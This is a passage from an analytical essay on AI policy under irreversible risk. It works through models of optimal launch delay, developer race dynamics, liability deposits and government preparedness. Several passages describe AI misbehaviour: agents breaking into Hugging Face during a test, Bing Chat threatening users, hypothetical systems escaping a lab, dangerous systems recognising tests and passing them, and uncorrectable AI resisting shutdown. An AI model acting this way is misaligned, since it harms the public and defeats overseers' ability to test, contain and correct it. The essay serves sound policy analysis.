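| Publishing a model for anyone to download | No complete recall is possible | Copies and modified versions |
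| Running a system that can take control and won't give it up | No way back | A permanent loss |
| Requiring incident reports | Repeal the law or let it expire | Little, apart from the information and the cost of the paperwork |
| Requiring approval before training | Repeal the law | Lost time, and an agency and large companies that may want to keep the rule |
| Halting development by international agreement | End the agreement | Years without better medicines, and a system of inspection that governments could abuse |

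Regulation can be hard to reverse. Officials and companies adapt to a rule and then have reasons to defend it, much as Collingridge described institutions growing up around a technology. Even the prospect of regulation can affect innovation. Gans cites a study which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. If a treatment is never developed as a result, the loss is permanent for the patients who die without it.

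But option value depends on how much people stand to lose as well as on how hard the act is to reverse. A legislature that passes a bad AI law can usually repeal it after some wasted years. If AI is uncorrectable, no legislature will be left to reverse the decision to release it. Rinehart prefers to rely on detection, but detecting a fault helps only if there is time to act on it, and recalls and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. His argument is much stronger for AI that people can correct, and for laws on matters such as hiring software, where a few years of delay would be regrettable but survivable.

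Climate economists have also had to weigh two irreversible acts. Building a wind farm too early wastes money that can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait for better estimates of the damage from warming. But carbon dioxide emitted during the wait stays in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise on this choice, in which it is better to wait for better information when emissions do little lasting harm. Above a certain level of irreversible harm, it is better to cut emissions at once, even though the information would have been useful.

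The case against releasing powerful AI can also be taken too far. Almost any large change is partly irreversible, so someone in 1780 could have called for delaying the industrial revolution on the same grounds, and the delay would have left later generations much worse off. Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. People in 1780 probably wouldn't have learned much about factories without building any, and they probably lacked institutions able to use what they learned. Those who want to delay AI have to show that researchers would make progress during the delay and that governments would act on it.

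Another objection is that a ban, too, gets only one try. If governments agree to halt AI development and a country secretly breaks the agreement, the others may never trust a second one. By then there may be more chips in more places, and better algorithms that need fewer of them, so a second ban would be harder to enforce. A halt might also push research into secret laboratories with weaker safeguards. These are good reasons not to declare a ban before anyone can enforce it. Still, people can usually try something else after a ban collapses, even if it isn't another ban. The exception is a ban that fails because someone has secretly built an uncorrectable system, in which case the system causes the permanent loss.

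Harm can also build up while a developer holds back a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to publish a model for download, and counts two losses from delay. These are a fixed loss for each year of waiting and the harm that accumulates before release, since people may get similar capabilities elsewhere. An analyst who counts only the harm after release will overstate the benefit of holding back.

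### What it costs to wait for proof

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding whether to wait. AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy, but it notes that testing before release has become harder, so the evidence could be getting worse as the need for it grows.

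The minister's example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose she refuses to hold back unless she is at least 95 per cent sure that AI is uncorrectable. One failed test takes her from 40 to 73 per cent, which isn't enough, so she releases AI for an average score of 27 when holding back would have scored 65. Two independent failures take her to 91 per cent and three to 98. If she runs three tests and AI is in fact uncorrectable, the chance that all three fail is

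$$0.4^3=6.4\%.$$

She would therefore release an uncorrectable system about 94 times out of 100, while following the evidence scrupulously by her own standard.

Demanding proof of safety can also block safe technology. To be 95 per cent sure that AI is correctable, she would need seven passes in a row. Even a correctable system would manage that only 48 per cent of the time, so if she allowed only seven tests, she would hold back a correctable system more often than not. With these scores, the sensible dividing line is the 42 per cent calculated above, which is based on how bad each mistake would be.

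Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is also biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and technology companies fund or employ many of them. Evidence from experience is also biased towards risks that have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights helped engineers to discount the warnings before its fatal tenth launch.

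Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Their paper compares his words with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill, and the two are hard to tell apart. The resemblance should make officials suspicious, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong. People also ask for more evidence when they don't have enough, and the evidence that smoking causes cancer was far stronger in 1965 than today's evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

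Casper and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a nutrition label is the second. They accept that ignorance about the risks can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to go ahead with a rule that produces information. The minister's example supports them. She has no result to respond to unless somebody makes developers run the test, so a law requiring it is worth having if its drawbacks amount to less than 8.2 points.

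They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In February 2025 they counted nine as fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States, though California's SB 53 has since put some of the others into force in that state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes what AI researchers around the world agree on, also says that governments could greatly help research by getting leading developers to report more.

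Critics object that so much paperwork would burden developers and that the information it produced would lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments, and that the reports will have served their purpose if they persuade a legislature to go further. Rinehart could still worry that a reporting law would stay in force after it stopped being useful. A law that expired after five years unless the legislature renewed it would address much of that concern, and legislators would have five years of incident reports to read before they voted.

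## How long to delay, and how rivals change the answer

A legislature that gives itself five years to study incident reports still has to decide whether to delay the launch of the most capable AI in the meantime. The answer depends on how much society loses with each year of delay and how much safer that year makes the eventual launch.

In this example with invented numbers, each year of delay costs 1 per cent of the value at stake, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if people launch today, and research reduces the risk by a tenth of itself each year. As a share of the full value, a launch in year $t$ is worth

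$$0.99^{t}\,(1-0.2\times0.9^{t}).$$

This is 80 per cent for a launch today and peaks at 84.3 per cent for a launch in year 8, when the risk has fallen to about 8.6 per cent.

If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, launching at once is best, because a year's delay would lower the risk only to 19.8 per cent and lose 1 per cent of the value at stake. But if the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 47 years, and the risk at launch is still about 50 per cent.

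Write $p$ for the current risk and $g$ for the fraction of it that a year's research removes. Waiting another year is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\,g}.$$

With $g$ at 10 per cent, people should wait until the risk falls below 9.2 per cent. With $g$ at 1 per cent, they should wait only until it falls to just above 50 per cent. If research achieves nothing, $g$ is zero and they should launch at once, however high the risk, because the only benefit of delay is what people learn from it.

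Launching at once despite a 90 per cent risk sounds mad, but it follows from assuming that never launching is no better than a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a catastrophe also destroys the world people already have, and that this world is worth as much as everything AI could add. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay then grows from 8 years to 15, and the risk at launch is about 4 per cent. If research doesn't reduce the risk at all, people should launch only if it is below 50 per cent.

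### Gradual adoption while watching for disaster

In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman described earlier, each sector decides when to adopt a technology that may prove harmful and hard to give up. If it is harmful, a disaster will reveal this at some random time, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. If the probability that it is harmful starts at $\mu_0$, then after $t$ years without a disaster it is

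$$\mu(t)=\frac{\mu_0\,e^{-\lambda t}}{1-\mu_0+\mu_0\,e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

If the probability that a technology is harmful starts at 40 per cent, and a harmful technology causes a disaster about once in ten years, the probability falls to 20 per cent after ten years without a disaster and 8 per cent after twenty.

Under the simplified rule given earlier, a sector should adopt AI once its extra output exceeds $\mu\lambda\eta L$, where $\eta$ is the chance that it can't switch back and $L$ is what it would then lose. Suppose three sectors would each gain 1 a year from AI and have an even chance of getting stuck with it. An advertising industry that could lose 40 should adopt immediately, a hospital system that could lose 100 should wait about ten years, and an electricity grid that could lose 240 should wait about twenty. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption across the whole economy should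 start slowly and then speed up.

The model suits a technology whose first disaster is bad but survivable, since people must survive it to stop using the technology elsewhere. It also assumes that a dangerous technology could cause a disaster at any time. If an AI system can't do permanent harm until it reaches a certain level of ability, or is waiting for a better opportunity, years without a disaster before then are no reason to think it is safe.

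### Growth against existential risk

The economist Charles Jones, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. While the AI runs, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year and there is a 1 per cent chance each year of human extinction. The society can switch the AI off whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. Writing $g$ now for the growth rate and $\delta$ for the yearly risk, Jones chooses the running time $T$ that maximises

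$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right),$$

which is the chance of surviving multiplied by how well off the survivors are. The best time to stop is when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because another car or holiday adds less to an already comfortable life, while death still takes away all of it. Jones starts the left side at about 6, and the right side is 10, so the society should run the AI until the left side reaches 10 and then stop.

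How long people should run advanced AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. If each doubling of income is worth the same to them (logarithmic utility), they should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster (a standard measure of that decline is 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should never start.

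Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lets them live longer. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and a risk of death is easier to justify if AI would also prevent deaths.

For correctability, the model's most important assumption is that society can switch the AI off. A society that planned to run the AI for four and a half years but couldn't then stop it would face the same 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, which adds up to 86 per cent over two centuries. The model also assumes the risk never falls, so people don't learn to reduce it by waiting.

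### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom presents a model in which the main benefit of superintelligence is longer life. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them. He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now.

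His simplest comparison is between launching at once and never launching. People have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

so the risk of extinction $x$ could be as high as 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

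Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes AI safer. Let $m_0=1/40$ be the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1=1/1400$ the rate after a successful one. The risk from launching starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$, where $r=-\ln(1-g)$ if it falls by a fraction $g$ each year. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

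more years if the launch is in year $t$. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay is

$$t^{*}=\frac1r\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or no delay if that is negative. The formula gives these results.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 0.1% a year | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
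|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 16.9 years | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. If research reduces the risk very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if progress is very slow, most people would die before the risk fell much.

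A 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year justified eight years of delay in the first example, but it justifies only eight months here. The delay is shorter because about one person in forty now dies each year, so each year of waiting loses about 2.4 per cent of the value at stake. People should therefore launch once the risk is below about 19 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the first example.

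In Bostrom's analysis, the delay lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years if people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, since much of the reward lies centuries away. Aversion to risk also lengthens the delay. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the delay shrinks, but only up to a point. With the same 3 per cent discounting and risk falling by a tenth a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above 34 per cent, because a short wait would improve the odds of reaching it. The old, the ill and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay.

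### Moving fast and then pausing

Research may not make AI safer at a steady pace. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow after some weeks or months, once the easy problems are solved. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and be ready to pause before full deployment.

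Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when AGI first becomes available, and falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for four months, 25 per cent for the next twelve, and 5 per cent after that. With Bostrom's death rates and no discounting, the best pause is 16 months, which halves the risk to 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 80 per cent, the best pause is nearly six years. In some of his scenarios, it is worth developing AGI faster so that the period of rapidly falling risk starts sooner.

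He also considers the case where developers don't know how risky their system is. In this version the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50. Developers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a risk of 80 per cent fails the test 80 per cent of the time. A single test at the start would lower the average to about 20 per cent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 per cent if it failed. Under the best policy, developers can launch early after several passes but must wait longer after failures.

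### What Bostrom leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom says that Bostrom's work has strongly influenced his views on AI, but he finds this paper of Bostrom's reckless. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom he and many other people care about. He also doubts that people value a very long life as highly as the model assumes. He suggests that ordinary people would think you were mad if you asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000.

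Haggstrom's strongest objection is that a patient consents to surgery, whereas a few companies or governments would be choosing for everyone. He thinks requiring the consent of every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and would settle for that of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

A related problem comes from Bostrom's suggestion that the risk could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. One reader noticed that if 97 per cent of the population were certain to be killed and the remaining 3 per cent lived for 1,400 years, the average lifespan would rise from 40 years to 42. The launch would therefore count as acceptable, although few people would compare it to surgery.

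Bostrom has answered some of these points. In the paper, he leaves future generations for later work and says that his results don't by themselves support any policy. He acknowledges that some people would want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but expects others to want a faster launch for their parents' sake, and the two to roughly cancel. In reply to readers, he said that a view that counts only existing people could be part of a sensible one, but that he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. In earlier work, he took the opposite approach and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely.

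This moral view has a large effect on the answer, though it is reasonable to study one view at a time. Another reader suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthens the delay from eight months to almost eleven years and cuts the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

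Critics also point out that superintelligence may not be the only route to a longer life. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer delay, even if it were only expected. He suggests that if people expected death rates from ageing to fall by 90 per cent within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. A more modest advance that doubled the average remaining lifespan to 80 years without superintelligence would lengthen the eight-month delay in the table to six and a half years. The case for haste therefore depends partly on how likely such advances are, which the paper doesn't estimate.

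### Whether a late pause would still be possible

A pause just before deployment is most useful if people can safely keep the finished system in a laboratory while they study it. They probably can if AI is correctable, because they can shut the system down when a test goes badly, repair it and try again.

If advanced AI can't be corrected, it may become dangerous before anyone decides to launch it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a system can do harm outside the laboratory before it is released. Bostrom acknowledges that launch may be gradual, but his calculation still assumes that the AI itself poses no danger before launch.

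Suppose that each year of the pause carries a 10 per cent chance that the system escapes and kills everyone. The best pause in the earlier example, with a starting risk of 20 per cent, then falls from 16 months to four, because the system is dangerous to keep. Releasing it sooner makes sense only if release removes the danger of escape. A system that would kill everyone if it escaped is a poor candidate for release, so the better conclusion is that developers should not have built it yet.

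The tests would also be less informative. Suppose the three most dangerous kinds of system in Bostrom's example, with risks of 80, 95 and 99 per cent, recognise the test and always pass. A pass then leaves the average risk at 51 per cent instead of lowering it to 20 per cent. Developers who followed his rule without allowing for this would launch early when they had the most reason to wait.

An earlier pause is safer because people can reliably contain weaker systems, but they learn less from studying them. A sensible compromise is to pause at the highest level of ability at which developers could still stop a system that resisted. Nobody knows exactly where that level is, so developers should leave a margin below it. Moving quickly until the pause, or going "swift to harbor", uses up that margin unless someone has already decided where to stop.

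Late pauses also have ordinary problems. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that whichever developer leads is only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military projects or become permanent. A worldwide ban could last longest, but it has the greatest risk of becoming permanent and of being enforced oppressively. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during any pause, so AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended.

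### Why rivals may launch too early

In the first example, the best time to launch was year 8. If two companies both plan for year 8 and the first to launch takes nearly all the profit, either can gain by moving to year 7. The other can respond by moving to year 6, and so on until one of them launches today, at a risk of 20 per cent instead of 8.6 per cent.

The finance scholar David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses this kind of race in a paper that first appeared in December 2025. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs $I$, and with probability $\pi$ the AGI is safe and worth $V$, of which the second player gets a share $S$. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them $D$. The leader and the follower can expect

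$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

Both expressions contain the same loss, $(1-\pi)D$, because holding back doesn't protect the follower from the leader's mistake. A player choosing between leading and following compares $L$ with $F$, and the loss cancels. Leading is better as soon as

$$V>V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi},$$

however large the catastrophe might be. But the leader can expect to gain from the launch only if $L$ is positive, which requires

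$$V>V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\,\pi}.$$

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, each player launches because it fears the other will, even though both expect to lose by launching.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, each player loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize, $V$. Leading beats following once $V$ is above 1.25, but the leader expects to gain from launching only if $V$ is above 3.75. If $V$ is 3, the leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower 2. Both would be better off if nobody launched, since each would then get zero, but a player who is sure the other is about to launch does better by launching first. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to 100 leaves the first threshold at 1.25 and moves the second to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of $V$ in which rivals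 launch at an expected loss.

In an independent paper that builds on Tan's, Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, works out exactly when this range exists:

$$D>\frac{I\,S}{(1-2S)(1-\pi)}.$$

If the winner takes everything, $S$ is zero and any chance of a costly catastrophe is enough.

The race is worse when each player thinks it is the more careful one. If a company believes its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 60, going first avoids an extra expected loss of $0.2D$. With $D$ at 10, that loss is 2, which exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the company would launch even if the AGI brought it no profit. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". So the people most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to launch if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

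### Restoring the value of waiting

In Tan's race the option value of waiting disappears, because a player who waits still suffers the catastrophe and also loses the prize. To restore it, a government could make the player who launches bear a cost that the other doesn't. If the leader alone has to pay $D_{\text{private}}$ after a catastrophe, the first threshold becomes

$$\frac{I+(1-\pi)D_{\text{private}}}{(1-2S)\,\pi}.$$

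A planner who cared about both players would count the catastrophe twice, once for each player. If the winner takes everything, a liability of $2D$ therefore makes the leader wait as long as that planner would. In the example, a liability of $2D$ is 20 and raises the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25. A liability of 10 would be enough to stop launches from which the leader expected to lose.

Tan accepts that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that no court could collect the money after human extinction. He suggests that developers pay a deposit beforehand and lose it if they deploy an AGI without independent safety certification, whether or not it causes harm. The deposit could be much smaller than his formula implies, because under the formula the leader pays only if the AGI proves unsafe, a 20 per cent chance in the example. The certain loss of 4 would deter a developer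 as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 20. The scheme works only if the certifier can recognise an unsafe system, which may be impossible if the system behaves well under test. A government that believes it would lose its independence by coming second might also choose to forfeit the deposit.

The players could also agree to share the prize. In the example, a binding agreement to give the second player 40 per cent would make the threshold 6.25 again. That share has to rise towards a half as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

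Inspections help at first, because a leader that can see its rival is years away has time to wait. But if inspections show that the rival is nearly ready, the slower player may rush out an unsafe system before it loses. According to Tan, this final rush makes inspections unreliable unless the players also share the prize. The rush is also a serious problem for Bostrom's late pause, because rivals would be most tempted to rush when he thinks a pause is most useful.

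Kapelko objects that all these remedies need an authority to impose them, and none exists over rival states. His alternative is a voluntary broker that helps AI companies share computers and data, and charges a fee on each deal to fund safety research. Since cooperation also speeds up the companies' progress, he sets the fee equal to the extra expected damage this causes. The scheme fails if too much of the research it funds makes AI more capable as well as safer. It could also fail if the possible catastrophe is very large, because the fee grows in proportion to the damage. The fee could then exceed what the companies gain from cooperating, and none would join.

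### When a shared danger can restrain rivals

Researchers at RAND have reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar games. According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither rushed. Mutual restraint becomes stable if the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first.

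The payoffs below are invented, with the first country's payoff listed first in each pair.

| Choices | Without catastrophe risk | With a shared expected loss of 2 if anyone rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First rushes, second holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| First holds back, second rushes | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both rush | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the catastrophe, rushing always scores one point more than holding back. With the catastrophe, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since 3 is better than 2. A country that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing, since −1 is better than −2. The loss from the catastrophe cancels in this second comparison, as in Tan's model, because the country suffers it either way. It doesn't cancel in the first, where the country suffers the loss only if it rushes.

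The two models therefore disagree mostly about what each side expects the other to do. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that waiting only lets the rival win. Abraham and colleagues consider an earlier choice, when both sides can still hold back. If the shared loss is $c$ and there is a probability $q$ that the rival will rush, rushing pays in this example only when

$$q>1-\frac1c.$$

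If the loss from a catastrophe is 2, a country should rush only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to rush. If the loss is 10, it should rush only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its rival will. The size of the catastrophe matters unless the rival is certain to rush. Tan argues that a warning shot, a serious accident short of human extinction, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs through liability or prize-sharing. That seems too pessimistic when each side still has some hope that the other will wait, but he is right that such an accident could also make a player go faster if it trusts only itself.

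*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. The competition becomes less stable when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repetition usually helps cooperation in such games because players can punish cheating in the next round, but that threat is weaker if one breakthrough could end the contest. In the last version, the dangers of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology build up over time, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate in limiting that spread.

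Governments can't use these models to estimate how likely a rival is to rush. But the results do suggest that a government should look for ways to lower that probability early, since a promise to wait is easier to believe from a country that couldn't launch soon anyway. Bostrom gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. The two countries could negotiate this most easily while each still believed the other was years from launching, but the evidence that they needed it would also be weakest then.

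## Building the capacity to act later and setting the triggers

A government that can't yet agree on a suspension with its rivals can still prepare for one. It can hire inspectors, pass the laws they would need and find out where the largest AI data centres are, without slowing any company down. It also has to decide what evidence would lead it to use these powers, preferably before the evidence arrives.

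### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI turn this kind of preparation into a general strategy. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary.

The strategy rests on four assumptions. First, companies may well develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them. Third, because it will have military as well as civilian uses, governments will have to oversee it to some extent. Fourth, the institutions needed for this oversight take years to build, so governments can't wait until the AI exists to start building them. The strategy depends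 most on the fourth assumption, because a government that could recruit experts and set up secure testing in a week would lose little by waiting.

Winter and Bullock use nuclear technology to argue against leaving AI to the market. They think overregulating nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution from other fuels, but hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear technology is, governments will regulate it, and those that haven't prepared will do it badly.

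Winter and Bullock also oppose a moratorium, or a licensing system that allows only AI already proven safe, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. The personal computer, for example, made a 1992 US law on home taping almost obsolete. They add that rules are hard to change once adopted, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped. They see no realistic chance of a ban in the near future, so they urge people who want one to support their measures in the meantime.

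Most of these measures would give governments better information. Companies would publish their general safety plans and send more sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, under which about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. Auditors would check whether the plans were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees could report serious dangers to the agency even if nobody had broken a law, since releasing a dangerous new model may be legal. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to deal with such risks.

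Governments would also share test results with their allies and make clear that AI companies can exchange safety information without breaking antitrust law. They would pay for more evaluations and set security standards to prevent model theft. They would hire more experts than they need now, and perhaps keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much government money as its American equivalent, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British figure far too low.

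The law would leave some definitions for regulators to update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run of R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new bill, whereas a regulator could have changed its own definition much faster. An earlier draft of SB 1047 left more to regulators. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies that the law would never apply to them, so flexibility can lose a bill some support.

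### How much to spend, and the objections

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing would be worthwhile if it had a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of the most important invention in history.

For money, the argument is fairly strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing institute costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of being useful. If it is useful, it lowers the risk of a $1,000 trillion loss by a hundredth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is

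$$0.05\times0.0001\times\$10^{15}=\$5\text{ billion},$$

or five times its cost. The argument is weaker for political capital. Legislators who use up their influence on a reporting law may have none left when they need a law that lets someone stop a dangerous system.

Critics worry that a government with new powers over AI will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept some risk of this and rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators. They also point out that collecting reports and hiring experts are hard to abuse. Bullock (2026), restating the argument in July, adds that companies may benefit too, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies would be better off with a government able to regulate precisely.

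Another objection is that flexible rules are less democratic, because officials can change them without a vote in the legislature. Winter and Bullock agree that flexibility and democratic control conflict, but think an unprepared government is more likely to do something very undemocratic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in secret. To people who prefer private regulators, they reply that a government office would still have to license and supervise those regulators. A group of companies can't legally force a reckless competitor to follow its standards, even if the standards are good.

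They take most seriously the risk that a government would use its new powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. As an example, they describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appears to have used such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet the same actions, such as forcing a company to change a model, might be necessary in a real emergency.

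### When the right to act comes too late

Leaving out emergency powers creates a problem if advanced AI can't be corrected. Like the transparency laws, most of the measures help people notice a fault and decide what to do, but give nobody the power to stop a system. Better security against theft does a little more, because it helps developers keep the ability to withdraw their models, which they lose if a model is stolen. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a loss of control would call for quick, decisive executive action.

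A narrower power might meet both concerns. For example, a law could let a named official suspend a particular training run for 30 days. The company could then resume unless a court extended the suspension. That power would be much harder to use against political opponents than a general power to direct AI companies.

Even with such a power, the government would have to use it before the harm became permanent. In the invented scores used earlier, light rules scored 100 if AI was correctable and 0 if it wasn't, while a long halt scored 50 and 70. Suppose a government follows light rules but switches to a halt when it receives a serious warning. Let $q$ be the chance, in the uncorrectable case, that a warning comes in time and the government acts on it. Let $f$ be the chance of a mistaken halt in the correctable case. If a halt that starts just in time works as well as one that starts today,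 the strategy scores

$$100-50f\ \text{ in the correctable case},\qquad 70q\ \text{ in the uncorrectable case}.$$

With a 10 per cent chance of a mistaken halt, this strategy scores 95 in the correctable case, five more than staged development does. To match staged development's 40 in the uncorrectable case, $q$ has to be at least 57 per cent. A 75 per cent chance of a timely warning and a 75 per cent chance that the government acts on it make $q$ only 56 per cent. So the strategy can compete with staged development only if warnings usually come in time and governments usually heed them.

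Winter and Bullock also favour going ahead because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is reasonable evidence about faults that people survive, but much weaker evidence about AI that cannot be corrected, since no one could look back on a technology that had ended human history.

One reader of Bullock's article praised it for separating the decision to build a capacity from the decision to use it, and thought the second decision would be harder. Governments can make it easier by settling part of it in advance.

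### Signposts and triggers

One way to do this is to use adaptive pathways, a method Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in a 2013 paper on environmental planning. Planners start with an action that suits present conditions, then work out when it would stop being good enough and what could replace it. They choose signposts, which are conditions to watch, such as sea level. They also agree on triggers, which are the observable events or measurements that will start a stated action.

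Imagine a town whose sea walls can cope with a sea-level rise of 50 centimetres. A tidal barrier could cope with much more but would take 15 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, the town should start building when the sea has risen by 35 centimetres. If it rises by two centimetres a year, the town should start at 20. Waiting for the walls to fail would leave the town unprotected for 15 years. The town also has to keep houses off the land where the barrier would go, or it may be unable to build the barrier when it needs to.

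A pathway for AI might look like this, with invented triggers.

| Action | Signpost | Trigger for the next step | When the action no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
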